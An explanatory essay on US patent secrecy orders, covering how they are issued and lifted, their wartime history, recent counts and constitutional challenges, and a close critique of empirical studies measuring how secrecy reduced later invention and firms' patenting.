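# How compulsory secrecy orders on inventions affect later research

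## What is a secrecy order, and how has the United States used it?

A secrecy order from the United States government bars a patent applicant from disclosing an invention and stops the patent office from granting the patent until the government lifts the order. Congress first authorized these orders during the First World War and made the power permanent in the early 1950s. Officials used it most heavily in the Second World War, on some 11,200 applications. About 6,500 orders were in force in late 2024.

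Secrecy orders are meant to keep useful technology away from foreign rivals. They may also hinder research at home, because inventors build on one another's work and cannot build on inventions they have never heard of. The size of this effect matters outside patent law too. A government would face much the same tradeoff if it considered classifying other research, such as techniques for making AI systems safe, so that only people it had cleared could see it.

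### The bargain behind a patent

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights over an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must publish it in enough detail that someone with ordinary skill in the field could make and use it. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), a study of the wartime secrecy orders, explains that this arrangement lets competitors see where the inventor's rights begin, gives later inventors something to work from, and allows anyone to make the product once the patent expires.

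Some legal scholars doubt that published patents do much to spread technical knowledge, because patent attorneys have good reason to disclose as little as they can and much of what a patent contains is available elsewhere. But Gross points out that a secrecy order, besides blocking publication of the patent, stops the inventor from describing the invention in a journal or to a customer.

Research on secrecy orders often uses two patent terms. "Prior art" is whatever was already public when the inventor filed, and examiners judge an invention's novelty against it. Patents cite the prior art closest to them, so citations roughly show which inventions built on earlier ones. A "patent class" is the technical category to which the patent office assigns an invention, such as antennas or synthetic resins, and it lets researchers compare similar inventions.

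### One application, from filing to release

The patent office screens every application for security soon after it arrives. According to a court motion by two federal employees' unions, described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this screening alongside their main work and spend little more than two minutes on each application. The unions had an interest in making the screening look minor, because they wanted to show that national security is a marginal part of the office's work. However, a former Commissioner of Patents gave a similar staffing figure in a sworn declaration, a few dozen people out of about 10,000.

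The screeners compare applications with a list of sensitive subjects, and the current list is classified. Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a law review article on private inventors, relies on a 1971 edition that became public. That edition includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable rafts, and a catch-all entry for any weapons system that might bring about "a unique result". The government released a 2009 edition with nearly everything blacked out except the broad headings, which match those of 1971. Inventors therefore have very little information for judging in advance whether an idea might be subject to a secrecy order.

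When an application matches the list, the patent office refers it to a defence agency such as the Navy, the Air Force or the Department of Energy. If the agency's head concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue the order. This applies even if the government did not pay for the invention and owns no part of it, according to *Invention Secrecy*, an overview by the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit research group.

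Orders vary a good deal in severity. An official notice, the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), sets out three types (USPTO is the US Patent and Trademark Office):

- Type 1 is aimed at unlawful exports. It permits the widest use of the technical data short of that, and lets the owner file for patents in certain friendly countries.
- Type 2 is for applications that contain classified technical data. The holder must handle them like any other classified material.
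- Type 3, the general order, covers whatever the other two do not fit, including orders from agencies outside the Department of Defense.

So a bare count of orders mixes something close to an export licence with something close to silence.

While the secrecy order is in force, the examiner continues to review the application, but stops once it is ready for allowance. An applicant whose claims the examiner has finally rejected must still appeal or lose the application, and will normally get no hearing until the order is lifted.

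In peacetime an order lasts one year, and the office renews it for another year each time the agency gives notice that the national interest still requires it. An order can be renewed any number of times. According to *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide to the statute by the law firm Sierra IP Law, an order in force during a war lasts until one year after hostilities end, and an order in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

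The applicant can petition for rescission of the order, or for a permit to disclose the invention to particular people. The patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides it, and an applicant who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The patent office expects only about five petitions for rescission a year and about twenty for permission to disclose or to modify an order. Petitions must be rare partly because most orders apply to government inventors and contractors, who knew what they were working on. Another reason, according to Nestor, is that applicants often do not know why the agency picked out their application, which makes it hard to argue that the agency was wrong.

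Knowingly and wilfully violating an order is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. The patent office may also treat the invention as abandoned, which rules out a patent and any claim for compensation.

An inventor can ask the agency to pay for the damage that secrecy caused and for any use the government made of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Damage is hard to prove because evidence of lost sales comes from customers, investors and licensees, the people the inventor was forbidden to talk to. In *Constant v. United States*, the court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and blocked demonstrations could support a claim, but the inventor received nothing after trial because the evidence of damage was speculative. A House committee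 also concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

In 2007, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, applied for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the government put the application under a secrecy order. They sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled in December 2015 for $63,000.

### From a wartime power to a permanent one

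Congress let the patent office withhold patents in 1917, for the duration of the First World War. It revived the power on 1 July 1940, after the fall of France and well before the United States entered the Second World War. Public Law 700 allowed the office to keep an invention secret for as long as disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". The only penalty at first was loss of the patent. A year later Congress added the fine and the prison term that still apply, and it barred Americans from filing abroad without permission, whether or not their inventions were under an order. Gross mentions that National Cash Register, for example, stood to lose its British rights unless it pursued an application that the American order forbade it to pursue.

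Gross used archival records to reconstruct how the wartime system worked. Applications went to one of 65 examining divisions, each covering one technical field, and the division's chief passed anything related to defence to a special office. There, technical staff from four agencies read it: the War Department (through a joint Army and Navy board), the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's wartime research through contracts with firms and universities. As soon as any one of the four recommended secrecy, the patent office issued an order. The applicant, who had no right of appeal, received a standard letter with instructions to tell nobody about the invention and a suggestion to offer it to the government.

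Lifting an order required the agreement of all four agencies and took two to six months. The system therefore favored secrecy even when officials were careful, as they mostly were according to contemporary accounts. One official wrote in 1945 of a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders alone. Gross found rescissions noted for only 311 of the 4,837 orders in OSRD's records. The War Production Board was more willing to see orders lifted. It reviewed its roughly 1,700 recommendations in 1944, and nearly all of those orders had been lifted by September 1945.

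Army records show 11,182 secrecy orders up to mid-June 1945, with a peak in 1943 and 1944. Gross puts the final total at about 11,200, or roughly one in 25 patent applications. The orders covered radar and cryptography but also synthetic materials, so they extended well into ordinary industry.

On 30 August 1945 a newly appointed commissioner, Casper Ooms, met with the agencies to discuss clearing the backlog. The War Department wanted some inventions to stay secret, and they agreed to give agencies 90 days to list exceptions. The resulting General Rescinding Order ended all other orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

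At the same meeting, the officials who had been running the wartime programme expressed doubts about a peacetime one. They feared that it would drive inventors away from the patent system, delay the spread of new technology and slow technical progress. These were guesses, but the officials had five years' experience of the policy and no obvious motive for criticising it.

Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (in force from February 1952) to replace the wartime authority, which was due to expire with the formal end of the emergency. That would have released any inventions still under secrecy orders. The Act kept the existing restrictions and penalties, but it gave orders a one-year term, where wartime orders had no expiry date, and gave applicants a right of appeal. It also allowed claims for damage caused by the secrecy itself. Under Public Law 700, an inventor could claim only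 for the government's use of the invention, and only if a patent was eventually granted.

The one-year term had little effect at first, because orders stayed in force during the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 over the Korean War. That emergency lasted nearly three decades, and yearly renewal began only in 1979.

### How many orders there are now

The patent office counts secrecy orders by fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. The figures below are from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. "John Doe" orders are secrecy orders imposed on private inventors.

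| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2024, though this somewhat overstates the change because 2020 was unusually quiet. An earlier edition of the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists between 85 and 132 new orders in each year from 2015 to 2019, still far fewer than the 356 in 2024. The Navy requested 168 of the 2024 orders and the Air Force 113. Type 2 orders on classified material rose from 8 to 94 in a single year, and general orders from 26 to 102. The counts don't include reasons, so the cause of the increase is unclear. None of the 356 orders fell on a private inventor, which suggests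 a change in how the military handles its own and its contractors' inventions more than a new interest in outsiders.

The fiscal 2025 figures are second-hand. *Your patent sucks*, a video on secrecy orders by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web page evidently updated since its date, gives the same total, with 102 new orders and 30 rescissions. 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543, so the figures are probably right. They would put 2025 back in the normal range.

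Secrecy orders are very few compared with patent applications. The patent office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that it received about 475,000 new filings in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before. That works out to about one order per 1,300 filings in 2024 and one per 4,700 in 2025. From 2005 to 2015, by Gross's figures, the rate was about one in 5,000. (The unions' motion put the number of orders at only about 50 a year, which fits 2020 but few other years.) The wartime programme issued orders at some two hundred times the rate of the peacetime programme in its ordinary years, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

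The rescissions may matter more than the new orders. Over the five years in the table, the government imposed 674 orders and lifted 81 of the roughly 6,000 in force. This looks more like the wartime habit of leaving orders alone, though the agencies may be reviewing each order carefully every year and finding the invention still sensitive. Either way, an inventor who receives an order today has no good reason to expect it to be lifted soon.

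Private inventors account for 76 of the 674 orders, about one in nine. Their cases have attracted most of the legal argument, partly because these inventors receive the orders without warning. Some of the best-known disputes were over civilian cryptography in the late 1970s. In 2012 the patent office asked for public comment on extending orders to inventions that matter for economic security.

### Whether the orders are constitutional

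Nestor argues that a secrecy order on a private inventor may violate the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court held that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against such bans. Nestor asks how restraining a private inventor's idea, which never belonged to the government, could be easier to justify than restraining the government's own secrets.

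The question is a good one, but the Act as a whole may well be constitutional. Courts have long accepted that a government may suppress some things in advance, classically the sailing dates of troopships, and some inventions surely belong in that category, as Nestor concedes. An inventor with a fairly harmless invention would have a stronger case by arguing that the Act was unconstitutional as applied to the order on that invention.

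Such an inventor would have trouble finding a time when a court would hear the case. When the Damnjanovics raised the First Amendment in their case, the Air Force replied that it had already lifted the order. The court agreed that the injury was in the past and that they had no standing to seek a ruling on it. Suing before an order is issued is also difficult, because a plaintiff has to show that the harm is imminent, and nobody outside the government can predict an order. Nestor cites the case of Farag, who asked for secrecy for his process for separating uranium isotopes. The Defense and Energy departments refused, so he sued to compel them. He lost because the court found the danger he described "too remote and generalized" to give him standing. Nestor reads that remark as casting doubt on secrecy orders in general. That reading seems too broad, since the judge was deciding whether Farag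 could sue, not whether the government may keep an invention secret.

Inventors can still sue while a secrecy order is in force. In 1958, a federal appeals court ruled that a judge could hear such a case behind closed doors if there was no serious risk of revealing military secrets. But the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out and sometimes ends the case. It can also rescind the order during the suit, leaving the inventor without standing, as happened to the Damnjanovics. Nestor searched legal databases and found two cases that raised the First Amendment against a secrecy order, and in one of them the plaintiff could not identify any order. Nestor proposes that Congress or the courts improve judicial review of active orders, or let inventors keep their standing after an order ends.

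Nestor also complains that inventions can easily escape the system. An order can cover only what inventors bring to the patent office, and American law lets them publish first and file within a year. Since 2013 the law has been even more lenient about disclosures made abroad. The director of the National Security Agency admitted the gap in 1979, when he said that if one inventor had gone to an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order."

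## How can anyone measure research that did not happen?

The inventions that a secrecy order prevents leave no record, so researchers have to estimate how many there would have been.

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), a study of peacetime secrecy orders, describes an ideal experiment. The same invention would exist in two worlds, open in one and secret in the other, and researchers would count the later inventions that built on it in each. Some would appear even in the secret world, because other people often know similar things and work on similar problems. The difference between the two counts would be the number of later inventions that secrecy prevented.

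Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a secrecy order, so they need a comparison to estimate it. To measure later research, they usually count forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents. But nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so its count during those years is zero regardless of how much related research other inventors do.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

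One approach is to wait until the orders end and then compare the formerly secret patents with open ones. Gross did this for about 243,000 patents filed between 1939 and 1945, comparing patents of the same class and filing year. The average patent received 4.6 citations. Patents that officials reviewed for secrecy and cleared received about 0.9 more than patents with no recorded review. Patents that officials ordered secret received 1.6 more than the cleared patents and about 2.5 more than the unreviewed ones.

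These figures more likely reflect officials choosing important inventions to keep secret than secrecy increasing later invention by half. One reviewer at the War Production Board wrote that he asked whether an invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy. Inventions that pass such a test tend to lead to later inventions whether or not they are kept secret. This is selection bias, because the two groups differed before the policy affected either of them. The simple comparison can't rule out that the secret patents would have been four or five citations ahead if they had been open from the start.

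Patents that officials reviewed and cleared are a better comparison group than patents in general, because an examiner had already flagged them as sensitive. But the gap of 1.6 suggests that reviewers could tell the more important inventions from the rest.

### Comparing long secrecy with short

Gross's remedy uses the fact that most wartime orders ended at about the same time, in late 1945. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for about five years, and one filed in early 1945 for less than one. Suppose the average citation counts looked like this (the numbers are invented):

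| | Open patents | Secret patents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 1940, long secrecy | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Filed in 1945, short secrecy | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The secret patents are ahead in both years because officials chose important inventions. If officials chose equally well in both years, the secret patents of 1940 should also have been 2 citations ahead, but they were ahead by only 0.5. The estimated effect of the extra years of secrecy is the difference between the gaps:

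(5.5 − 5) − (6 − 4) = −1.5 citations per patent

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing secret patents with open ones accounts for anything else that changed between 1940 and 1945, as long as it affected both groups alike.

The method fails if officials became choosier during the war, because the secret patents of 1945 would then have been better for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The share of reviewed patents that officials ordered secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. If reviewers had lowered their standards, the later secret patents would have been weaker and the method would understate the damage. If examiners had started forwarding only stronger candidates, it might overstate the damage. Gross found no sign in the agencies' papers that the standard changed, and features that tend to correlate with later citations, such as a patent's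 length, stayed stable. A large shift therefore seems unlikely, though patent length is a crude guide to importance.

Gross also tested whether secrecy orders affected firms' citations of their own patents, and found no effect. An order does not hide an invention from the firm that made it, so it should not reduce these citations. But a difference in quality between the secret patents and the others would show up in these citations too.

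### Finding a partner for each patent

De Rassenfosse and colleagues used matching, pairing affected patents with similar unaffected ones and comparing what happened next. To have something to count while an invention was secret, they used its antecedent patents, the older public patents that it cited.

Suppose a secret radar invention cites an old antenna patent. If the radar invention had been public, other engineers would have improved on it, and some of their patents would have cited the antenna patent too. Under secrecy, those improvements and their citations may never appear. To estimate the loss, researchers can compare the antenna patent with another one filed in the same year but cited by a radar invention that stayed public. If both had three citations when the secrecy order was issued, and the first then receives two more while the second receives four, the estimated loss is two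 citations. One pair proves little because citation counts vary for many reasons, but those differences should average out over hundreds of patents.

Other differences between secret and open inventions will average out only if secrecy is the one systematic difference between the groups, and researchers can match only on what they can see. Two antenna patents with identical records may have had quite different prospects. Patent classes are also broad. In *Text matching to measure patent similarity*, Arts, Cassiman and Gomez (2018) proposed pairing patents by their wording, and experts from several fields judged this an improvement on matching by official class. De Rassenfosse and colleagues matched on class but also tried a stricter version that required the secret and open inventions to cite at least one patent in common.

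Both studies have another problem that better matching would not solve. Suppose an engineer who would have improved the secret invention improves an open one instead. The secret side loses one follow-on invention and the open side gains one, so the gap grows by two, but the total number of inventions stays the same. Some of any measured loss may therefore be research that moved elsewhere.

### Two margins

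The two studies also measure different things. De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared secrecy with no secrecy, which economists call the extensive margin. Gross compared longer secrecy with shorter secrecy, the intensive margin. (The term also covers heavier against lighter secrecy, such as a firm with most of its applications under orders against a firm with only a few.)

The effect of lengthening secrecy (the intensive margin) can differ a lot from the effect of imposing it at all (the extensive margin). Suppose that an open invention leads to ten later ones, an invention kept secret for a year leads to seven, and one kept secret for five years leads to six. Extending secrecy from one year to five then results in one fewer later invention, while five years of secrecy results in four fewer than none. A small effect of lengthening secrecy therefore would not show that secrecy itself has a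 small effect.

Gross's comparison is closer to the extensive margin than the label suggests. The patent office published nothing until it granted a patent, so even open applications stayed unpublished for years. Applications filed in 1940 waited an average of 2.3 years, and a secrecy order added about two and a half years. By 1945 the average wait had grown to four years, and an order added no measurable delay. The latest secret patents therefore came out at about the same time as open ones, although their inventors had been barred from discussing them for a few months.

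### What a citation records

Patent citations serve a legal purpose, though they look like the references in a scientific paper, and examiners often add them. *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2009) found that examiners supplied 63 percent of the citations on the average patent granted from 2001 to 2003, and every citation on 40 percent of patents. Before 2001, the patent office did not record who had added each citation. According to *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025), even the later labels are unreliable, because applicants suggested some of the "examiner" citations and attorneys chose some of the "applicant" ones.

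In the wartime data, examiners made most and perhaps nearly all of the citations. Gross sees this as partly an advantage, since examiners tend to look for technical similarity. A citation therefore shows that a later invention resembled an earlier one, but not that the later inventor knew of it. Someone who had a similar idea independently is still counted as a follower. Because this happens whether or not the earlier invention was secret, it adds citations to both groups and makes the percentage loss from secrecy look smaller than it was.

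A more serious problem would arise if examiners treated formerly secret patents differently. Examiners tend to reuse familiar references, and they might never have become familiar with a patent that arrived years late. Gross replies that this would have affected early and late secret patents equally. That seems doubtful, because a patent filed in 1940 reached the public files long after its contemporaries, while one filed in 1945 did not. Gross also gives a better reply, which is that examiners, as far as Gross could establish, had access to applications under secrecy orders because they needed them to settle disputes over who had invented something first.

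Citations from the war years are also missing, because the patent office began printing them on patents only in February 1947. Gross expects this to affect secret and open patents of the same age similarly. But an open patent granted in 1942, unlike a secret one, could have gathered citations for years before 1947, so the surviving data probably understate the effect of secrecy.

Recent citations also have problems. *Patent citations reexamined* (Kuhn, Younge and Marco, 2020) found that a small minority of applications now produce most citations, and that citing and cited patents have become less alike. This hardly affects the wartime study, but it could matter more for the peacetime one, which follows citations for years after each secret patent came out.

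Patent citations also miss much of the later research. Only granted patents carry them on the front page, so the count leaves out the nearly half of applications that inventors withdraw or abandon. It also omits scientific papers, products and trade secrets that build on a patent, and it gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor adjustment.

References in the body of a patent may be a better guide than front-page citations to what inventors knew. In a survey of patent attorneys by Verluise and colleagues, these references were 19 to 44 percent more likely than the applicant's front-page citations to have come from the inventor. They are much rarer, though, and fewer than 5 percent of patents from before 1947 contain any. Neither study of secrecy orders used them.

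### Using the wording of patents

Researchers can also trace influence through the words in patents. Gross listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between July 1940 and June 1945, then counted later patents with those stems in their titles. One of the stems, "radar", appears in more than 2,000 later titles. This count does not depend on examiners or on the 1947 rule.

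The count of new words has to rely on patent titles because the scanned text of old patents is full of errors. For example, "radar" first appears in the scanned text in a patent from 1863. Fewer than 100 of the word stems came from secret patents, a small sample. Selection bias is a problem here too, because later patents used words from secret patents more often than other new words. Gross therefore again had to compare patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. Secrecy can also distort the count, because engineers who never saw a secret patent might invent the same thing and call it something else. The count would then show a loss where there was none.

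In *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies*, Arts, Hou and Gomez (2020) tested several measures of influence on patents linked to honours such as the Nobel Prize. Counting how often later patents reused a new pair of words identified these patents better than counting citations did. Of 75,449 patents that reused a new single word, only 4.1 percent cited the patent that had introduced it, compared with 0.9 percent of similar patents that did not use the word. Words and citations are therefore related but capture largely different things, so a result that appears in both is more convincing than one that appears in either alone.

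De Rassenfosse and colleagues used a broader text measure. A language model turns each patent into a list of numbers, and patents with closer lists should be more alike. The researchers counted the later patents whose similarity to each antecedent patent was above a set level.

The choice of model can change the answer. In *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics*, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how similar each year's patents were to one another from 1836 to 2023. An older method based on word counts showed similarity rising for a century from 1850, while a newer model showed a steady fall. The newer model agreed much better with human judgments of similarity. The model used in the peacetime secrecy study was not among the seven the paper compared. Comparisons across two centuries are especially hard because technical language changes so much, so a comparison between patents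 of the same class and year should be less sensitive to the model.

Comparing texts could also fill in some of what citations leave out. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) presents a model that compares patents directly with scientific papers. Neither secrecy study traced follow-on work this way.

### Fewer patents or fewer inventions

Even with a perfect count of patents, researchers could not tell whether firms had stopped inventing or had only stopped applying for patents because they feared secrecy orders. Citations and text matches would fall in either case. If the firms were still inventing, other inventors would learn less from their work, but customers might still get the products.

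Both studies offer only indirect evidence of whether a fall in patenting reflects less research or a switch to trade secrets. Gross reasons that large firms would switch most readily, so a fall concentrated among small firms would suggest less research. This is plausible, but a small firm that lost its main patent to a secrecy order might also stop applying for patents and keep inventing.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe inventions for which nobody filed a patent application. They separated citations by firms that did research for the Department of Defense from citations by other firms. Defence contractors know about secrecy orders and have a reason to avoid them, while most other firms have little reason to think about them. A fall in citations from the other firms would therefore be harder to explain by avoidance, unless their patent attorneys had warned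 them about the orders.

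## What did wartime secrecy orders do to the firms that received them?

A firm that received a wartime secrecy order had no patent on its invention, could not show it to customers without permission, and did not know when the order would end. Some owners did not know the patent office could issue such orders until they received one. They then had to decide whether to keep working in a field where their next invention might also be put under a secrecy order.

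Gross investigated their decisions by checking which patent owners kept patenting after the war. Simply comparing each owner's patenting before and after its first secrecy order would be misleading, because an owner can only receive an order by filing an application, and owners who file one application tend to file others around the same time. Patenting would therefore look unusually high around the order regardless of the order's effect.

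Gross compared owners by their secrecy rate, the share of an owner's applications from 1940 to 1945 that officials ordered secret. The sample consists of 476 owners with at least one patent from before 1940 and at least one wartime secrecy order. Requiring an order excludes owners who never worked on anything sensitive and who probably differed in other ways. Because every owner in the sample received an order, the results measure how outcomes varied with the secrecy rate, not what a first order did.

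Gross recorded whether each owner filed for at least one patent in 1930–34, 1935–39, 1946–50, 1951–55 and 1956–60, leaving out the war years, and then fitted this equation:

chance of patenting = owner's usual level + general level in that period + β × secrecy rate

Each period has its own β, measured against 1930–34. A negative β after the war means that, relative to lightly affected owners, heavily affected owners were less likely to patent than they had been in the early 1930s. The term for the owner's usual level removes lasting differences between owners, such as size.

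### Leaving the affected field

The first results cover patenting in the same field as the secrecy orders. A field is a broad technical category that combines several patent classes, and the secrecy rate covers only the owner's applications in that field. The table gives β for different groups of owners. An asterisk marks estimates that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

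| Owners | 1935–39 | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | −0.27* | −0.30* | −0.25* |
| Wartime research contractors | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Other owners | 0.09 | −0.40* | −0.38* | −0.26* |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −0.27 | −0.67* | −0.65* | −0.40* |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

Owners heavily affected by secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the field, and the difference lasted at least until 1960, fifteen years after most orders ended. Gross suggests two reasons. A firm that has moved its staff and equipment to other work may find it too expensive to move back. Congress also extended the secrecy policy to peacetime in the early 1950s, so owners in sensitive fields still had reason to worry about new orders.

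The 1935–39 column checks the method. There were no secrecy orders yet, so a large negative number would suggest that these owners were already in decline. The number for all owners is positive and could easily be chance, so it gives no sign of an earlier decline. The number for small owners is −0.27, which could also be chance, but part of their later fall may have begun before the war. Measured from the late 1930s instead, the fall for small owners is about 0.40 in 1946–50, 0.38 in 1951–55 and only 0.13 in 1956–60. The same change of baseline makes the fall for all owners larger, at more than 0.4 in every period.

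Gross found no detectable effect on wartime research contractors, the firms and universities that worked for the OSRD. The estimates are imprecise, and those for 1946–50 are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.45, so contractors may have suffered a moderate loss. But they probably did better than other owners, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the contractors' estimate of 0.12 and the other owners' −0.40.

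Contractors may have been protected because they had a government customer who could use and pay for secret work. But they were also much larger than other patent owners, and included Bell Labs, General Electric and Westinghouse. Contractors made up 0.2 percent of patent owners in the 1940s but filed 19 percent of the patents, so it is hard to tell whether their contracts or their size protected them.

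Contractors held between 60 and 80 percent of the secret patents throughout the war, so most secrecy orders went to owners for whom Gross found no loss of later patenting. The loss was concentrated among the owners of the remaining 20 to 40 percent.

### What the estimates mean for a single owner

A β of −0.27 means that the chance of patenting in the field would fall by 27 percentage points more for an owner with all its applications in the field under secrecy orders than for a hypothetical owner with none. For a small owner in 1946–50, the difference is 67 points, enough to lower a firm's chance of patenting from 80 percent to 13 percent.

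Few owners were at either extreme. For an owner with a secrecy rate of 0.25, the obvious calculation is:

0.25 × (−0.27) = −0.07

This suggests a fall of about 7 percentage points, but it assumes that each additional secrecy order did the same damage. Gross tested this by sorting owners into three groups, with rates up to 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 0.75. Relative to the lowest group's, the highest group's probability of patenting in the field fell by 27, 30 and 24 points in the three post-war periods. The middle group's fell by 9 or 10 points, which could be due to chance. Gross concludes that the most heavily affected owners account for the effect.

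An owner with a rate of 0.25 belongs to the lowest group, which is the baseline for the others, so the results contain no estimate of that owner's loss. The figure of 7 points takes the loss of owners who had nearly everything under secrecy orders and scales it down in proportion to the rate. It might be right, because the middle group's fall is roughly what a straight line would predict. But the data also fit a pattern in which owners lost almost nothing until most of their work in a field was secret.

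Small owners seem to have been more sensitive to secrecy orders. In the middle group, their probability of patenting in the field fell by 25 to 33 percentage points, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Giving up patenting altogether

An owner who left one field might have moved to another, so Gross also estimated the effect on the chance of patenting in any field:

| Owners | 1935–39 | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
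|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 | −0.27* | −0.36* | −0.21 |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −0.23 | −0.47* | −0.51* | −0.32* |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | 0.16 | −0.31 | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| All pre-war patents in one field | −0.52 | −0.61* | −0.85* | −0.67* |
| Pre-war patents in several fields | 0.14 | −0.32* | −0.37* | −0.22 |

Some heavily affected owners evidently stopped patenting altogether, at least for a while. In the abstract of the published article, Gross says firms shifted their patenting away from the affected classes. The estimates support the claim that owners left those classes, but they don't measure whether owners patented more in other fields.

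The largest effects are for owners with all their pre-war patents in one field. Gross takes this as a hint that firms with no other line of research had more trouble adapting. This is plausible, but the evidence is the weakest in the table. There were only 87 such owners, and their figure for 1935–39, before the secrecy orders existed, is already −0.52. The problem is clearer when Gross sorts owners into groups. Among owners focused on one field, those with secrecy rates above 0.25 had fallen 62 points behind those with rates of 0.1 or less by the late 1930s. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the orders can't have caused it.

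The way the secrecy rate is calculated may explain this. Every owner in the sample had at least one order, so an owner with a single wartime application has a rate of 1, and a rate of 0.1 or less requires at least ten applications. Heavily affected owners therefore tend to have filed little during the war. Some may have been giving up on research anyway. Others may have received an order early in the war and stopped filing because of it, which would have raised their secrecy rate. The equation adjusts for an owner's usual level of patenting but not for a decline that began during the war.

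This problem is worst for newcomers, the owners with no patents before 1940. Gross's estimates of the effect on their chance of patenting in any field are −0.60, −0.52 and −0.35 in the three post-war periods. But an inventor whose only application ever was ordered secret counts as a newcomer with a secrecy rate of 1 who never patented again. Such inventors have no pre-war record from which to judge whether they would have continued.

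The problem is less serious for the full sample. Heavily affected owners were not falling behind in the late 1930s, and the fields with the most secrecy orders kept growing after the war, so a general slump in those fields is an unlikely explanation. The orders probably drove some owners away, but the size of the effect is uncertain, especially for the smallest owners.

### Did these firms stop inventing?

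Patenting fell more among small firms than among large ones, which is Gross's main reason for thinking that firms did less research and did not just switch to trade secrets. This argument assumes that large firms switch more readily, a premise that comes from economist Ivan Png's research on a law that protects trade secrets. Png studied firms choosing between patents and secrecy in ordinary times, so his findings may not apply to firms under secrecy orders.

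Gross's measure of patenting is a bigger problem for this argument. It counts an owner as patenting if the owner filed for at least one patent in five years. A firm that usually filed for fifty could switch nearly all its work to trade secrets and still count, while a firm that usually filed for one would no longer count if it kept a single invention secret. The measure would therefore show a larger fall among small firms even if firms of every size had switched to trade secrets to the same degree.

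The contrast between large and small firms is clear only for patenting in the affected field. For patenting in any field, the estimates for large owners are −0.31, −0.45 and −0.20, which are not far from those for small owners but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Gross suggests that some large firms may have benefited from secrecy orders because the orders held back their rivals. The estimates for large owners don't rule this out, but they are all negative after the war.

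Records of research spending or laboratory staff could show whether firms stopped inventing, but Gross's study relies on patents.

### Du Pont's catalogue

Secrecy orders could also have kept products off the market. Vannevar Bush, the director of OSRD, reported that its contractors worried that foreign companies might therefore reach the world market before American ones. Gross looked for evidence in the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer and the firm with the most secrecy orders. Chemicals are a good test because the invention is often the product itself, so a firm can hardly sell it without disclosing it.

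Gross collected word stems that first appeared in the title of a chemical patent filed between 1940 and 1945, and kept the 572 that referred to chemical compounds or processes. Of these, 45 came from secret patents. Gross then searched for all of them in five editions of the catalogue:

| Edition | Found, of 45 stems from secret patents | Found, of 527 other stems |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 (4%) | 40 (8%) |
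| 1944 | 0 (0%) | 50 (9%) |
| 1946 | 1 (2%) | 59 (11%) |
| 1949 | 3 (7%) | 61 (12%) |
| 1955–56 | 6 (13%) | 81 (15%) |

Terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 editions, but there was no significant gap in later editions. Terms from patents that officials had reviewed and cleared appeared about as often as the rest. This is what one would expect if secrecy orders delayed sales rather than preventing them.

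However, this result depends on only roughly eight missing entries. If the secret terms had appeared as often as the others, Gross would have found about four in 1944 and five in 1946. The gap is probably real, because chance would produce a zero like the one in 1944 only about one time in a hundred. How long the gap lasted is much less certain. In 1949 the secret terms still appeared only a little more than half as often as the others, but a difference of that size among 45 terms could not be distinguished from chance.

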